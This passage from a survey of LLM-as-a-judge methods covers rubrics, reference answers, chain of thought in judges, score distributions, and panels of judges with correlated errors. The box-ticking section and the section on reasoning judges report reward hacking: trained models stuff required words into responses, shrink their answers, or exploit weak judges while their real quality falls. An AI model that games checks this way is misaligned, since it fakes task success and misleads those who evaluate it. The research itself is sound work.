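o3's lead is partly circular, because it helped to set the labels for the hard set. The labels also contain errors. People agreed with 85% of a sample from both sets, so even a perfect judge might score only about 85%. Accuracy on ordinary criteria should be higher than these figures suggest, since the researchers had discarded every criterion on which the four judges agreed at once.

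Judges did better when they checked each criterion in a separate request instead of the whole list at once. GPT-4.1, writing out its reasoning in both cases, had a balanced accuracy of 70.4% with whole lists and 82.2% with single criteria. The method also changed the scores of the model being judged. Three judges checked the same responses from a small Qwen model. When they checked whole lists without reasoning, the share of criteria they marked as met ranged from 55% (GPT-5.1) to 80% (GPT-4o). When they reasoned first and checked one criterion at a time, the range narrowed to between 62% and 74%.

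A study from RAND, a US research organisation, seems to point the other way. Dev, Paskov and colleagues (2026), in *Simpler Is Better for Autograders*, compared five ways of using a model to predict expert grades. The simplest was to give the model the whole rubric and ask for one grade. In a more elaborate method, a model split the rubric into smaller criteria, and an algorithm chose their weights using 85 synthetic examples. The table gives the average distance from the experts' grades as a share of the scale:

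| Task and grader | Whole rubric, one grade | Separate weighted criteria |
|---|---|---|
| School essays, GPT-4o | 0.119 | 0.155 |
| School essays, GPT-4.1 | 0.134 | 0.136 |
| Responses to harmful requests, GPT-4o | 0.105 | 0.196 |
| Responses to harmful requests, GPT-4.1 | 0.098 | 0.235 |

An error of 0.119 is roughly two-thirds of a grade on the essays' six-point scale. On a sample of 47 essays, GPT-4.1's scores with the whole rubric were slightly closer to the experts' scores than those of three administrative assistants, at less than a thousandth of the cost.

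The graders had different tasks in the two studies. Pan and colleagues used criteria that people had written or checked, and each criterion had its own label. In the RAND study, a model wrote the smaller criteria, and the graders had to reproduce an expert's overall grade, which may not be a weighted sum of separate parts.

RAND's biology test is closer to Pan and colleagues' work, because it came with lists of specific points an answer should contain. Checking these one at a time cut Claude 3.5 Haiku's error from 0.263 to 0.155. GPT-4.1's error rose from 0.120 to 0.144, but that is within the margin of error for a test with only 48 answers. Separate checks therefore seem most useful for definite requirements and weaker judges, while a single grade may work better for an overall quality such as persuasiveness. The RAND study didn't test reasoning models, so its advice may not apply to them.

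### Reference answers

A judge that doesn't know the right dose of a drug can't check whether an answer gives it. *No Free Labels* (2025) compared model judges with financial professionals. Without a reference answer, the judges agreed closely with the professionals only on questions the judges could answer correctly themselves. Giving the judges a reference answer written by an expert largely solved the problem.

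In *LLM Judges Can Be Too Generous When There Is No Reference Answer*, Kranti and Vajjala (2026) ran similar tests in three languages. Without a reference answer, the judges tended to accept wrong answers. Adding a reference answer reversed up to 85% of the verdicts, depending on the setting, and the changes generally matched human judgments.

References can also help with open-ended requests, though less. Lyu and colleagues built HREF, a benchmark of 4,258 prompts with human-written responses. On a smaller set with human preferences, they tested whether showing a judge the human-written response raised its agreement with annotators, who hadn't seen that response. Agreement rose by 3.2 points for GPT-4 (to 62.6%) and by 1.7 points for Llama-3.1-70B, but fell by 1.9 points for the smallest Llama judge. The effect on the 70B judge varied by task:

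| Task | Agreement without the human response | With it |
|---|---|---|
| Questions about a supplied passage | 64.8% | 73.0% |
| Reasoning over numerical data | 66.8% | 73.8% |
| Creative and other free writing | 64.1% | 70.3% |
| Brainstorming | 65.3% | 62.5% |
| Fact checking | 69.0% | 64.0% |

HREF therefore uses whichever method agreed best with people on each type of task. This combination reached 69.4% agreement, compared with 67.0% for a single annotator. HREF chose the methods on the same data it used to measure agreement, so 69.4% is probably slightly too high.

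*The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (2026) concludes that a reference helps when only one answer is acceptable and hurts when it is one of many acceptable answers. The evidence that it helps is strong, with a reference raising a judge's balanced accuracy from 0.645 to 0.919 on 500 pairs. The evidence that it hurts is weaker. A judge given a reference summary wrongly flagged more correct sentences in other summaries, but the increase was statistically significant under only one of two scoring methods. HREF's result for brainstorming fits the conclusion, but its result for free writing doesn't.

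An incomplete reference makes a judge too strict. In *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection* (2026), judging 624 answers against references was too strict in 66 cases and too lenient in five. Judges may also fail to apply the reference. *Judging Against the Reference* (2026) replaced correct references with wrong ones and found that scores became unreliable when the reference contradicted what the judge had learned in training.

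### Unwritten requirements and box-ticking

A common objection to rubrics is that they miss whatever their authors didn't think of. The rubric in the landlord example has no criterion for threats, and a more accurate judge couldn't have made up for that. A criterion worth −8 points for threatening Mr Hall would have cut the rival's score from 83% to 17%, below the friendly email's 25%.

Some tests add general requirements to limit such gaps. ComplexBench includes questions on whether a response is helpful and factually correct. *Jais 2* (2026), a report on a family of Arabic-centric models, describes an IFEval-style test in which a response scores zero if it is incoherent, very repetitive or in the wrong language, however many explicit requirements it meets. These rules catch failures that testers can expect in any task, but not problems specific to one request, such as the threat to stop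 paying rent.

The other half of the objection is that checklists reward box-ticking. This is a particular risk when developers train a model on the checks themselves. Pyatkin and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter model called Tülu with rewards for passing code checks. They then tried adding a reward model that rated the response as a whole:

| | IFEval | IFBench | AlpacaEval 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
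| Before this training | 81.1 | 25.5 | 33.5 |
| Rewards from code checks only | 92.2 | 44.6 | 21.3 |
| Code checks and a reward model | 86.1 | 30.0 | 31.6 |

With code checks alone, the model followed requirements much better but lost about a third of its AlpacaEval score. When GPT-4.1 judged responses against the prompts without the added requirements, it also rated this model's responses lower than the original model's. In one extreme case, a prompt asked how a flower shop should cut its prices to earn the most profit, and required certain words and highlighted passages. The response repeated the required words in bold many times. Adding the reward model prevented most of the AlpacaEval loss but also removed much of the IFBench gain.

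Goldstein and colleagues found similar behaviour when they trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on code checks. The model's median response shrank from 114 words to 28.5, and some responses contained little except the required words. As an alternative, they put criteria about content into the reward, so that a response with perfect formatting and no real content would earn almost nothing. The model trained this way didn't show the same tendency to game the checks.

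The two training sets also differed in topic, but responses did not shrink in a version that combined IFEval-style prompts with content criteria either, so these criteria probably reduce box-ticking. They improved general instruction following only slightly. The model's scores rose by 0.9 points on AdvancedIF, a test with expert-written rubrics, and by 0.3 on ComplexBench, while training on code checks alone lowered them by 1.8 and 0.8.

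## Chain of thought in the judge

A judge can write out its reasoning before giving a verdict, whether it is checking a rubric or comparing two answers. Zheng and colleagues found that this helped GPT-4 notice wrong answers to maths questions. Results for open-ended outputs are more mixed. Reasoning can help a judge find a fault, but it can also hide how close the decision was.

### The mode and the mean

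Before it writes each token, a language model assigns a probability to every token that could come next. A judge that is about to write a score from 1 to 5 therefore has a probability for each of the five scores. If p(s) is the probability of score s, testers can use either the most likely score (the mode) or the average score (the mean):

$$\text{mode} = \arg\max_s\, p(s) \qquad\qquad \text{mean} = \sum_s s\,p(s)$$

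If the judge always writes its most likely token, the score in its text is the mode of its score distribution. To calculate the mean, testers need the probability of each score. If they can't get these probabilities, they can sample many judgments and average the scores.

In this invented example, a judge scores two responses:

| | p(3) | p(4) | p(5) | Mode | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Response A | 0.45 | 0.55 | 0 | 4 | 3.55 |
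| Response B | 0 | 0.55 | 0.45 | 4 | 4.45 |

The judge leans towards B, but the two distributions have the same mode, so a tester who reads only the mode records a tie. *TrustJudge* (2025) analyses a similar pair of distributions mathematically and identifies this loss of information as a main reason a judge's scores can contradict its own pairwise choices.

Suppose the judge reasons before scoring. Once it has written "a solid answer with a few gaps, so it deserves a 4", it will almost certainly write 4 as the score. If it reaches that conclusion about both responses, both means are close to 4.00 and B's lead of 0.90 disappears.

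The judge might have reasoned its way to a 5 on another attempt, so the uncertainty still exists across attempts. With z standing for a reasoning text,

$$p(s) = \sum_z p(z)\,p(s \mid z)$$

Given a single reasoning text z, the judge's distribution over scores, p(s | z), puts nearly all its weight on one score. The average of these distributions over many reasoning texts can still be spread out, but a tester who generates only one text sees only one narrow distribution.

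In *Distribution-Calibrated Inference time compute for Thinking LLM-as-a-Judge*, Dadkhahi, Trabelsi and colleagues (2025) found such sharp peaks in judges that reason. They therefore generate several reasoning texts for each pair of answers and count the verdicts, so they can tell a 5–4 split from a 9–0 one. In the example above, if reasoning left the overall probabilities unchanged, one sampled attempt per response would put B ahead 70% of the time and produce a tie 30% of the time. Averaging nine attempts would almost always put B ahead, but would take nine times as much compute.

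### When a direct verdict does better

Wang, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution*, found that taking the mean of the judge's distribution consistently worked better than taking the mode. They also found that chain of thought narrowed the distributions and often made the judgments worse.

Ties probably account for part of the mean's advantage. On a five-point scale, two responses often share a mode but almost never have exactly the same mean. Breaking a tie raises accuracy if the judge's slight leaning is right more than half the time. These invented results for 100 pairs, with ties counted as half right, show how this can change the case for reasoning:

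| | Right | Wrong | Tied | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct verdict, mode | 45 | 15 | 40 | 65% |
| Direct verdict, mean | 71 | 29 | 0 | 71% |
| Verdict after reasoning | 54 | 16 | 30 | 69% |

A tester who reads the mode would conclude that reasoning helps, and one who reads the mean would conclude that it hurts.

In pairwise comparison, the mean matters most when the judge's verdict changes with the order of the answers, because the average probability can still favour one answer.

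Reasoning still helped smaller models in Wang and colleagues' pairwise rankings. A small model may not produce a useful preference between two answers until it has compared them step by step.

The study used only one short prompt for each setting, so its chain-of-thought results may depend on the wording. More recent work supports the finding about the mean. Liu, James and colleagues (2026) found in *JudgeMoE* that scores based on the whole distribution were usually better than a single decoded score, although the best scale range varied by judge and dataset.

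### Thinking mode in small Qwen judges

The case for reasoning is stronger in Jayarao, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges*. They tested three small Qwen3 models, which can answer with thinking mode on or off, on the original RewardBench. Every pair of responses appeared in both orders. The researchers also tried to improve the direct verdicts by adding examples, a rubric or a reference answer to the prompt. The largest model, with 4 billion parameters, had these accuracies:

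| | Chat | Chat Hard | Safety | Reasoning | Relative computation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct verdict | 95.1% | 60.1% | 84.2% | 77.1% | 1.0 |
| With seven labelled examples | 94.3% | 69.4% | 91.7% | 79.2% | 8.2 |
| With a rubric | 93.2% | 68.9% | 95.3% | 78.5% | 1.3 |
| With a reference answer | 95.1% | 70.3% | 90.0% | 85.7% | 1.4 |
| Thinking mode | 96.1% | 78.8% | 87.7% | 96.1% | 1.8 |

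Thinking mode raised the average by 10.5 points while using less than twice the computation. The biggest gains were in the reasoning category, which covers maths and code, and in Chat Hard. Most Chat Hard pairs come from LLMBar, so this result is directly relevant to instruction following.

Rubrics worked better for safety. Each part of the benchmark had its own rubric, and the safety rubrics explained what a proper refusal should contain and when a refusal would be excessive. A judge can't easily work out such a policy by thinking longer.

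Thinking mode raised the smallest model, with 0.6 billion parameters, from 64.0% to 83.0% on Chat. On Chat Hard and Safety, the model stayed below the 50% expected from guessing, so reasoning can't make up for a judge that is too weak to understand the comparison.

Jayarao and colleagues also tested whether irrelevant changes affected the 4-billion-parameter model's verdicts. When they swapped the order of the answers, 83.4% of its verdicts stayed the same without thinking and 91.3% with it. When another model made the worse answer longer, 73.9% stayed the same without thinking and 83.5% with it. Thinking also reduced the average effect of false hints, such as a claim that 90% of people preferred one of the answers. All these results come from small models of one family, so they may not carry over to the stronger judges that most benchmarks use.

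### Consistency with and without an explanation

Feng, Wang and colleagues (*Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?*, 2025) tested larger judges without human labels. They collected 650 questions with six answers each, and had each judge compare every pair of answers in both orders. They counted how often a judge's preference changed when the answers swapped places, and how many verdicts they would have to change to get a consistent ranking. Six models of different strengths wrote the answers in the easy version of the test, while Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote all six in the hard version.

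The judges normally explained their decision before giving it. When told to give only the verdict, most became less consistent in both versions. On the hard version, Qwen3-30B's results got 52% worse, while a few of the strongest judges, including DeepSeek-V3, stayed stable or improved.

A judge can be consistent without being accurate. For example, a judge that called every pair a tie would get a perfect score on both consistency measures. Still, judges with more inconsistencies tended to make more errors on questions with known labels (a rank correlation of 0.89 across 13 models).

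Feng and colleagues attribute many of the inconsistencies to judges changing their standards between comparisons. A judge might prefer answer A to B because A is more accurate, then prefer B to C because B is friendlier. They had the judge write one rubric per question and use it for every pair of answers, which cut the first kind of inconsistency by 16.1% and the second by 11.0%. Raising the reasoning effort of OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b from low to high helped only slightly. Part of the benefit of an explanation may therefore come from settling on criteria, which a judge can do once per question instead of for every pair.

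### Judges trained to reason

Most models with a thinking mode learned to reason by solving problems, but developers can also train a model to reason about how to judge answers. *JudgeLRM* (Chen, Hu and colleagues, 2025) trained two Qwen2.5 models to write their reasoning and then score two answers from 1 to 10. It used reinforcement learning, in which a model makes many attempts and learns from the reward each one earns.

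For each attempt, the judge earned 1 point for correct formatting and another 2 for picking the right winner or correctly calling a tie, but lost 1.5 for a wrong verdict. It could also earn up to 1 point for scores close to the reference scores and 0.2 for a gap at least as large as the reference gap. Suppose the reference scores are 8 and 5. A judge that gives 7 and 5 earns 1 + 2 + 0.6 = 3.6 points, and one that gives 5 and 8 earns 1 − 1.5 = −0.5. The reward depends on the format and the scores, so the model has to learn what reasoning leads to good verdicts.

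On PandaLM, a set of about 1,000 comparisons with human labels, the trained 7-billion-parameter model agreed with people 78.3% of the time, compared with 64.0% for the original model and 73.6% for a version trained conventionally on the same kind of data. DeepSeek-R1, a much larger reasoning model, scored 78.7%. The gains were larger in categories where more comparisons required reasoning, although there were only five categories. The comparison with the conventionally trained version doesn't isolate the effect of reasoning, because the training method changed too.

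Longer reasoning was not better in itself. When Chen and colleagues added a small bonus for reasoning longer than 120 tokens, agreement stayed at 78.3% and the F1 score fell from 75.1 to 71.3.

The training also had uneven effects on other tests. On Feng and colleagues' hard comparisons, the 7-billion-parameter JudgeLRM failed to reverse its verdict 21% less often than the original Qwen model, but the 3-billion-parameter version failed 10% more often. Chen and colleagues had reported that their models were more consistent, but they tested them on data from the same collection as the training examples.

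A further test of a judge is whether another model can learn to exploit it. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) describes models trained on rewards from small Qwen3 judges and scored independently by gpt-oss-120b. With judges that didn't reason, the models' rewards kept rising while their scores from gpt-oss-120b fell to a very low level. Reasoning judges were harder to exploit. The models trained with them reached a higher peak score from gpt-oss-120b, and their later decline was less severe.

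### Where reasoning pays for its cost

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Is Not Free*, compared the verdicts Qwen3 models gave with and without thinking first. They tested models with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters on JudgeBench and both versions of RewardBench. Thinking improved accuracy most clearly in maths and coding. On safety and knowledge, it brought small improvements at best and sometimes lowered accuracy.

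In the individual cases the researchers looked at, reasoning helped when the judge had to verify something, such as the steps of a calculation. It made little difference when the better answer was obvious, as it often was for short factual questions. It did harm when the judge considered things that didn't matter. For example, if someone asks for the capital of Australia in one word, "Canberra" is the better answer, but a judge that reasons at length might credit a rival answer for also explaining how the city was founded.

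For the 4-billion-parameter model, thinking used 3.4 times as many tokens as a direct verdict on a set of mostly safety-related pairs and 11.2 times as many on a set of more general pairs. Jayarao and colleagues' figure of 1.8 is not comparable with these because they estimated total computation, including reading the prompt.

Because reasoning helps only on some pairs, Zhang and colleagues trained a small neural network to decide when to use it. The network takes a numerical summary of the instruction and both answers and selects either a direct verdict or thinking mode, within a fixed compute budget. On held-out data from the same sources as its training examples, the network was at least as accurate as always reasoning, with about half the computation. It was often more accurate, because it skips reasoning on some of the pairs where reasoning does harm. On the three benchmarks, which were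 not in its training data, it also did better than using thinking mode equally often on randomly chosen pairs.

### Better prompts or a better judge

Chain of thought is only one way to make a judge's procedure more elaborate. Liu, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *REIFE*, tested 15 procedures with 25 open models on 1,030 labelled pairs, including those from LLMBar. The pairs all concern instruction following, so the study is especially relevant to open-ended outputs. These are some of the average accuracies:

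| Procedure | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Analyse each answer separately, then compare them | 67.9% |
| Write some criteria first, then compare | 67.1% |
| Direct verdict | 66.2% |
| Chain of thought, then the verdict | 65.6% |
| Debate between several roles, one round | 62.4% |
| Assess several aspects in one response, then decide | 60.8% |

The best procedure was only 1.7 points more accurate than a direct verdict. The choice of model mattered far more. Averaged over all the procedures, accuracy ranged from 50.3% for Gemma 2B to 84.2% for Llama 3.1 405B. With direct verdicts, replacing Llama 3.1 8B with the 70B version raised accuracy from 67.0% to 82.9%.

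Weaker models generally gained more from a better procedure. When Liu and colleagues picked the best procedure for each model and dataset, Mistral 7B improved by 9.4 points on average and Llama 3.1 405B by 3.2. These gains are probably too high, because the researchers chose the procedures using the same results they reported. Weak judges did best when they analyzed each answer separately, while strong judges did better with written criteria combined with a reference answer they wrote themselves.

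Standard benchmark prompts didn't improve scores either. With GPT-4o as the judge, Arena-Hard's prompt, which tells the judge to answer the question itself first, scored 83.0%, compared with 85.7% for a direct verdict. On JudgeBench, GPT-4o did better with Arena-Hard's prompt than with a simple one. The judge's own answer helps it check JudgeBench's problems, which have right answers, but may distract it when many answers are acceptable.

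### Why the results differ

Much of the disagreement comes from differences in the tasks. Reasoning helps most when a judge can verify an answer by working through it, and most of the positive results come from such tasks. On the MT-Bench pairs in Liu and colleagues' study, where the labels record people's preferences, accuracy was 70.7% with direct verdicts and 70.2% with chain of thought. The Chat category of RewardBench is closer to everyday requests, but the 4-billion-parameter Qwen model already scored 95% there, which left little room for improvement.

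The benefit of chain of thought also depends on the judge's strength, and judges of middling strength may gain the most. The 0.6-billion-parameter Qwen model was too weak to benefit on difficult chat comparisons. Stronger judges can benefit less because their direct verdicts are already good. Zhang and colleagues found that the benefit shrank as their models grew larger, and the stable results for DeepSeek-V3 fit this pattern.

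"Reasoning" can also mean either step-by-step reasoning requested in the prompt or a model's thinking mode. *SLMJury* (2026), a study of small judges, distinguishes these from each other and from a quick verdict of at most ten tokens. Some models can't give a quick verdict because they use up the ten tokens on reasoning.

This difference may explain why results on LLMBar seem to conflict. In Liu and colleagues' study, asking 25 models for chain of thought barely changed their average accuracy on LLMBar's adversarial pairs (53.5% without it and 53.6% with it). Those models came out before thinking modes became common. Qwen3-4B, however, gained almost 19 points on Chat Hard, which contains the same pairs, when it used the thinking mode it had learned in training. OpenAI's early reasoning model o1-mini also fits this explanation. It had the highest accuracy on the adversarial pairs (88.6%) of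 the 38 general models that Liu and colleagues tested with direct-verdict prompts, though GPT-4o was slightly better over all four datasets.

Finally, the studies read the verdicts differently. Jayarao and colleagues and Zhang and colleagues compared the judges' choices with and without reasoning. Wang and colleagues used the probabilities behind the direct verdict, which made it a stronger baseline. Reasoning could therefore look better in the Qwen studies partly because the direct verdicts didn't show how close the decisions were. This can't explain gains as large as the 19 points in the reasoning category, where the judge needed to find errors.

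Many instructions call for both reasoned and direct judgments. For a detective story, a judge may need to reason about whether the clues support the ending, but the mean of the scores it gives without reasoning first may better reflect how enjoyable the story is. Testers could score these qualities separately and check each method against human labels before choosing one.

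## Averaging verdicts and panels of judges

A tester who doubts a single verdict can combine several from the same judge or from different models, and these two methods reduce different errors.

Suppose a judge grades essays from 1 to 10. Some of its error on an essay would recur in every run, perhaps because the judge misses a factual mistake or dislikes the tone. The rest changes from run to run. Let v_L be the variance of the lasting errors, v_R the variance of the random ones, and ρ the correlation between different judges' lasting errors. If k equally good judges each grade an essay n times, the variance of the average grade's error is

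$$\text{Var} = v_L\left(\rho + \frac{1-\rho}{k}\right) + \frac{v_R}{kn}$$

More runs shrink only the last term. More judges shrink both terms, but the first can't fall below ρ × v_L. With invented values of 0.8 for v_L, 0.2 for v_R and 0.4 for ρ, the results are:

| Grades averaged | Error variance |
|---|---|
| One judge, once | 1.00 |
| One judge, nine times | 0.82 |
| Nine judges, once each | 0.40 |
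| Nine judges with unrelated errors, once each | 0.11 |

The formula leaves out any tendency that all the judges share on every essay, such as grading half a point too low, and averaging doesn't reduce it. *Evaluating Multimodal LLMs for Inpatient Diagnosis* (2026) needed more than 10,000 grades, too many for doctors to give, so it averaged the grades of three models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic. This jury was consistently stricter than panels of experts, so the researchers calibrated it on 300 expert scores.

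### Asking one judge again

Yagubyan (2026), in *The Coin Flip Judge?*, had GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini compare 29 pairs of good answers 50 times each. On average, 13.6% of a judge's verdicts on a pair differed from its most common verdict. If every pair had that rate, the majority of three runs would match the most common verdict 95% of the time (0.864³ + 3 × 0.864² × 0.136). Reaching 95% actually took 11 runs, because about half of the pairs produced nearly all the differing verdicts. On those pairs, the majority of 15 runs matched the most common verdict only 90% of the time.

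The target in this calculation is the judge's own majority over 50 runs, which can be wrong. Haldar and Hockenmaier (2025), in *Rating Roulette*, measured accuracy against human labels instead. They asked three open models whether summaries were consistent with their source articles:

| Balanced accuracy | Average single run | Majority of three runs | One run without sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 59.1% | 61.4% | 58.4% |
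| DeepSeek-R1 (distilled) | 69.8% | 72.3% | 69.3% |
| Qwen3-32B | 79.4% | 80.6% | 79.2% |

Turning off sampling makes a judge's verdicts more consistent, but it didn't make these judges more accurate, and it may not make their verdicts fully repeatable. At temperature 0, Yagubyan's two judges still departed from their usual verdicts 2.8% and 7.9% of the time. Yagubyan attributes this to technical variation in OpenAI's service, but the order of the answers apparently also varied between runs, so position bias could have contributed.

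Averaging repeated verdicts does not remove a consistent bias. The most repeatable judge that Norman and colleagues tested, for example, had a strong position bias. Changing the input between runs can help more. Testers can swap the order of the answers, and they can also reword the prompt, which can average out errors that depend on its wording. In Yagubyan's study, a second prompt with the same meaning changed the majority verdict in 5 of 20 cases.

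Random errors also average out across the instructions in a test. Repeated judging is therefore less useful for a benchmark with 500 instructions than for a test with 20, or for a developer who needs the right verdict on one output.

### The case for a panel

*Replacing Judges with Juries* proposed replacing one large judge with several small ones from different companies. The panel consisted of Command R from Cohere (where the researchers worked), Claude 3 Haiku and GPT-3.5. Each model judged every output separately. On questions with a reference answer, each marked the output correct or incorrect, and the researchers combined these verdicts by vote. On Arena-Hard, they averaged the models' scores on a five-point scale.

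The table compares the judges with human annotators on three sets of questions, and with Arena's ranking of models:

| Judge | Natural Questions (κ) | TriviaQA (κ) | HotpotQA (κ) | Arena ranking (τ) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.627 | 0.841 | 0.830 | 0.667 |
| Command R | 0.734 | 0.902 | 0.815 | 0.676 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 0.749 | 0.894 | 0.873 | 0.722 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.726 | 0.859 | 0.833 | 0.730 |
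| Panel of the three small models | 0.763 | 0.906 | 0.867 | 0.778 |

The panel beat GPT-4 on all four tests and its own best member on three. Its lead over that member was small on the question sets, at most 0.014 in kappa. Part of its lead over GPT-4 came from GPT-4's prompt. When the researchers told GPT-4 not to overthink and to ignore the answer's wider factual accuracy, its kappa on Natural Questions rose from 0.627 to 0.725.

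The panel was also more consistent across the models it judged. The difference between the accuracy a judge gave each model and the accuracy people gave it had a standard deviation of 2.2 points for the panel and 6.1 for GPT-3.5, the highest of any judge. Running all three members of the panel cost seven to eight times less than running GPT-4 Turbo, at $1.25 rather than $10 per million input tokens and $4.25 rather than $30 per million output tokens.

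### Condorcet's theorem and its condition

The theoretical argument for panels goes back to the Marquis de Condorcet, who published his jury theorem in 1785. Suppose each of k jurors, with k odd, picks the right one of two options with probability p, independently of the others. The majority is then right with probability

$$P_k = \sum_{j=(k+1)/2}^{k} \binom{k}{j} p^j (1-p)^{k-j}$$

If p is above 0.5, P_k rises towards 1 as the jury grows. If each juror is right 70% of the time, a jury of three is right 78% of the time and a jury of nine 90%.

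Jurors are independent if, once the right answer is fixed, one juror's mistake makes another's no more likely. Competent independent jurors still often agree, because they are often right. Model judges can easily break this condition. If a history essay gives a wrong date that is common on the internet, several models may have learned the same date and accept it. If all nine judges make exactly the same mistakes, the jury's accuracy stays at 70%.

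The effective number of votes measures how far a panel falls between these extremes. Ignoring run-to-run noise, the average of k equally variable judges with a mean error correlation ρ̄ has 1 + (k − 1)ρ̄ times the variance it would have if they were independent. The panel therefore carries as much information as this many independent judges:

$$k_{\text{eff}} = \frac{k}{1+(k-1)\bar\rho}$$

The formula comes from survey sampling, where neighbours' answers tend to resemble each other. For nine judges with a correlation of 0.391, the denominator is 1 + 8 × 0.391 = 4.128, and 9/4.128 is 2.18. However many judges join, the number can't exceed 1/ρ̄, which here is 2.56:

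| Judges | 1 | 2 | 3 | 5 | 9 | No limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Effective votes | 1.00 | 1.44 | 1.68 | 1.95 | 2.18 | 2.56 |

### Nine judges, about two votes

Kohli (2026) measured the figure of 0.391 in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, which tested nine models from seven families, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3. Three datasets came from ChaosNLI, a collection in which 100 people labelled every item. In MNLI and SNLI, the judge decides whether a statement follows from a text, contradicts it or does neither. In AlphaNLI, it picks the likelier of two explanations. The most common human label counted as correct. Kohli also used pairs of responses from RewardBench, and took 1,000 items from each source.

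| | MNLI | SNLI | AlphaNLI | RewardBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Effective votes | 2.18 | 2.35 | 2.48 | 1.99 |
| Panel's accuracy | 72.0% | 77.7% | 88.7% | 92.7% |
| Best single judge | 71.8% | 84.2% | 91.2% | 95.5% |
| Prediction for independent judges | 94.0% | 91.7% | 96.3% | 99.5% |

The panel did as well as its best member on MNLI and clearly worse on the other three. The last row comes from a simulation that gave each judge its real error rates for easy, medium and hard items but drew the errors independently.

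All nine judges gave the same label on 319 MNLI items, and 9.1% of those labels were wrong, compared with about 0.02% if the errors had been independent. Some of these "errors" are matters of opinion. On the 51 items where every judge missed the correct label, an average of 35% of people had also chosen the panel's answer. But ambiguity can't explain all of the shared errors, because the nine judges were still equivalent to only 2.67 independent votes on items where at least 80% of people agreed.

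Choosing judges from different companies didn't remove the correlation between them. The most correlated pair was Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, at 0.60, while the two OpenAI models had a correlation of 0.44. Rewording the prompt or raising the temperature made almost no difference on MNLI. Chain of thought raised the correlation to 0.456, reduced the effective number of votes to 1.94, and lowered the panel's accuracy from 72.0% to 69.2%. Kohli's explanation is that shared reasoning amplifies shared errors, though the experiment doesn't show why the correlation rose.

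More sophisticated voting methods also helped little. Kohli tried the Dawid–Skene method, which infers each judge's error rates from patterns of agreement, and a vote weighted by each judge's accuracy on labelled items. The better of the two closed at most 11% of the gap between the panel and the prediction for independent judges. A third method, which gives less weight to judges with similar errors, closed 21% of the gap on RewardBench but lowered accuracy on AlphaNLI, so Kohli considers it unstable.

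Every task in the study has a fixed set of labels, and three of the four tasks have little to do with open-ended outputs. The comparison with the best judge is also somewhat unfair to the panel, because identifying the best judge requires trusted labels, and Kohli chose it using the same items he used to measure its accuracy.

### Larger and stronger panels

Adding more judges to a panel provides little extra information. Li, Yu and Li (2026), in *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?*, tested 32 models on the three ChaosNLI tasks and found that the whole panel was equivalent to between 1.97 and 2.23 effective votes. The count depends on what the panel is for. When the goal was to estimate how human opinion divides on an item, instead of picking the most common label, the 32 judges did about as well as 2.3 to 3.8 randomly chosen people. A measure of how varied the judges' deviations from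 human opinion were gave a count of 4.2 to 6.5.

Li and colleagues had more success changing which judges were on the panel. They started with the five or seven most accurate judges and replaced one or two of the strongest with models ranked 15th or lower. The best swaps raised accuracy by 0.1 to 1.1 points, because the strong judges had largely duplicated each other's verdicts. These gains are probably overestimates, since they chose and scored the panels on the same items. Finding such swaps again also requires labeled data.

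Stronger judges don't necessarily make more independent errors. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, compared several panels on 400 pairs from RewardBench:

| Panel | Members' average accuracy | Majority's accuracy | Error correlation | Effective votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five small open models | 66% | 70.5% | 0.20 | 2.77 |
| Three Gemini models | 87% | 88.2% | 0.42 | 1.64 |
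| GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 | 92% | 93.3% | 0.56 | 1.41 |
| Six frontier models and five small ones | 78% | 91.5% | 0.19 | 3.83 |

Wrong labels could explain part of the high error correlation among the best judges, because good judges will all be marked wrong on a mislabeled pair. If 2% of the labels were wrong and the judges' other errors were independent, judges with 92% accuracy would still have an error correlation of about 0.23.

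The last panel has the highest effective number of votes but is less accurate than the three frontier models from different companies. The effective number of votes depends on how much the judges' errors overlap, not on how many they make, so adding weak judges can raise it while lowering accuracy. On another dataset, on response safety, the mixed panel was the most accurate in the study, at 71.3%.

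Correlated votes can also make significance tests overconfident. If ten judges compare two systems on 100 instructions, there are 1,000 votes but still only 100 instructions. Hossain and colleagues compared a test that treats every vote as an independent observation with one that treats each instruction as a single observation. In samples of 100 pairs from one part of RewardBench, the first test gave a significant result 79% of the time and the second 52%. One side was better according to the labels, so the extra findings weren't false. But if two systems were equally good, the same overconfidence would produce false findings that one was better.

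### Juries on rubric criteria

*Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* is closer to open-ended evaluation. Its judges applied rubrics to learners' essays, chatbot conversations, answers to health questions and other texts from nine human-labeled datasets. The jury's verdict was the median grade from GPT-5.6 Luna, Gemini 3.8 Flash and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, or their majority vote on yes-or-no criteria.

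The jury never beat the most accurate single judge. It tied on one set, trailed on eight, and was significantly worse on three. The largest gap, 12.8 points, was on the essays, where Gemini matched the human grade about 30% of the time and the other two about 15%. The two weaker judges often agreed, and so outvoted Gemini. Choosing the best judge on the same data again favours the single judge, but that could hardly explain a gap this large.

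Adding a different kind of judge, Jev, didn't help significantly either. Jev is a "decision model", which gives a probability for each permitted answer and writes no text. Of 84 criteria on which Jev was confidently wrong, the jury of language models gave the same wrong answer on 82.

### Average judges, best judges and favouritism

Without labels to identify the best judge, a panel can still be a good choice because it is usually more accurate than its average member. On MNLI, the panel was 4.5 points more accurate than the nine judges' average of 67.5%. All four of Hossain and colleagues' panels in the table above also beat their average member. On the safety pairs, however, the majority vote of GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 was less accurate (68%) than the average member (71%).

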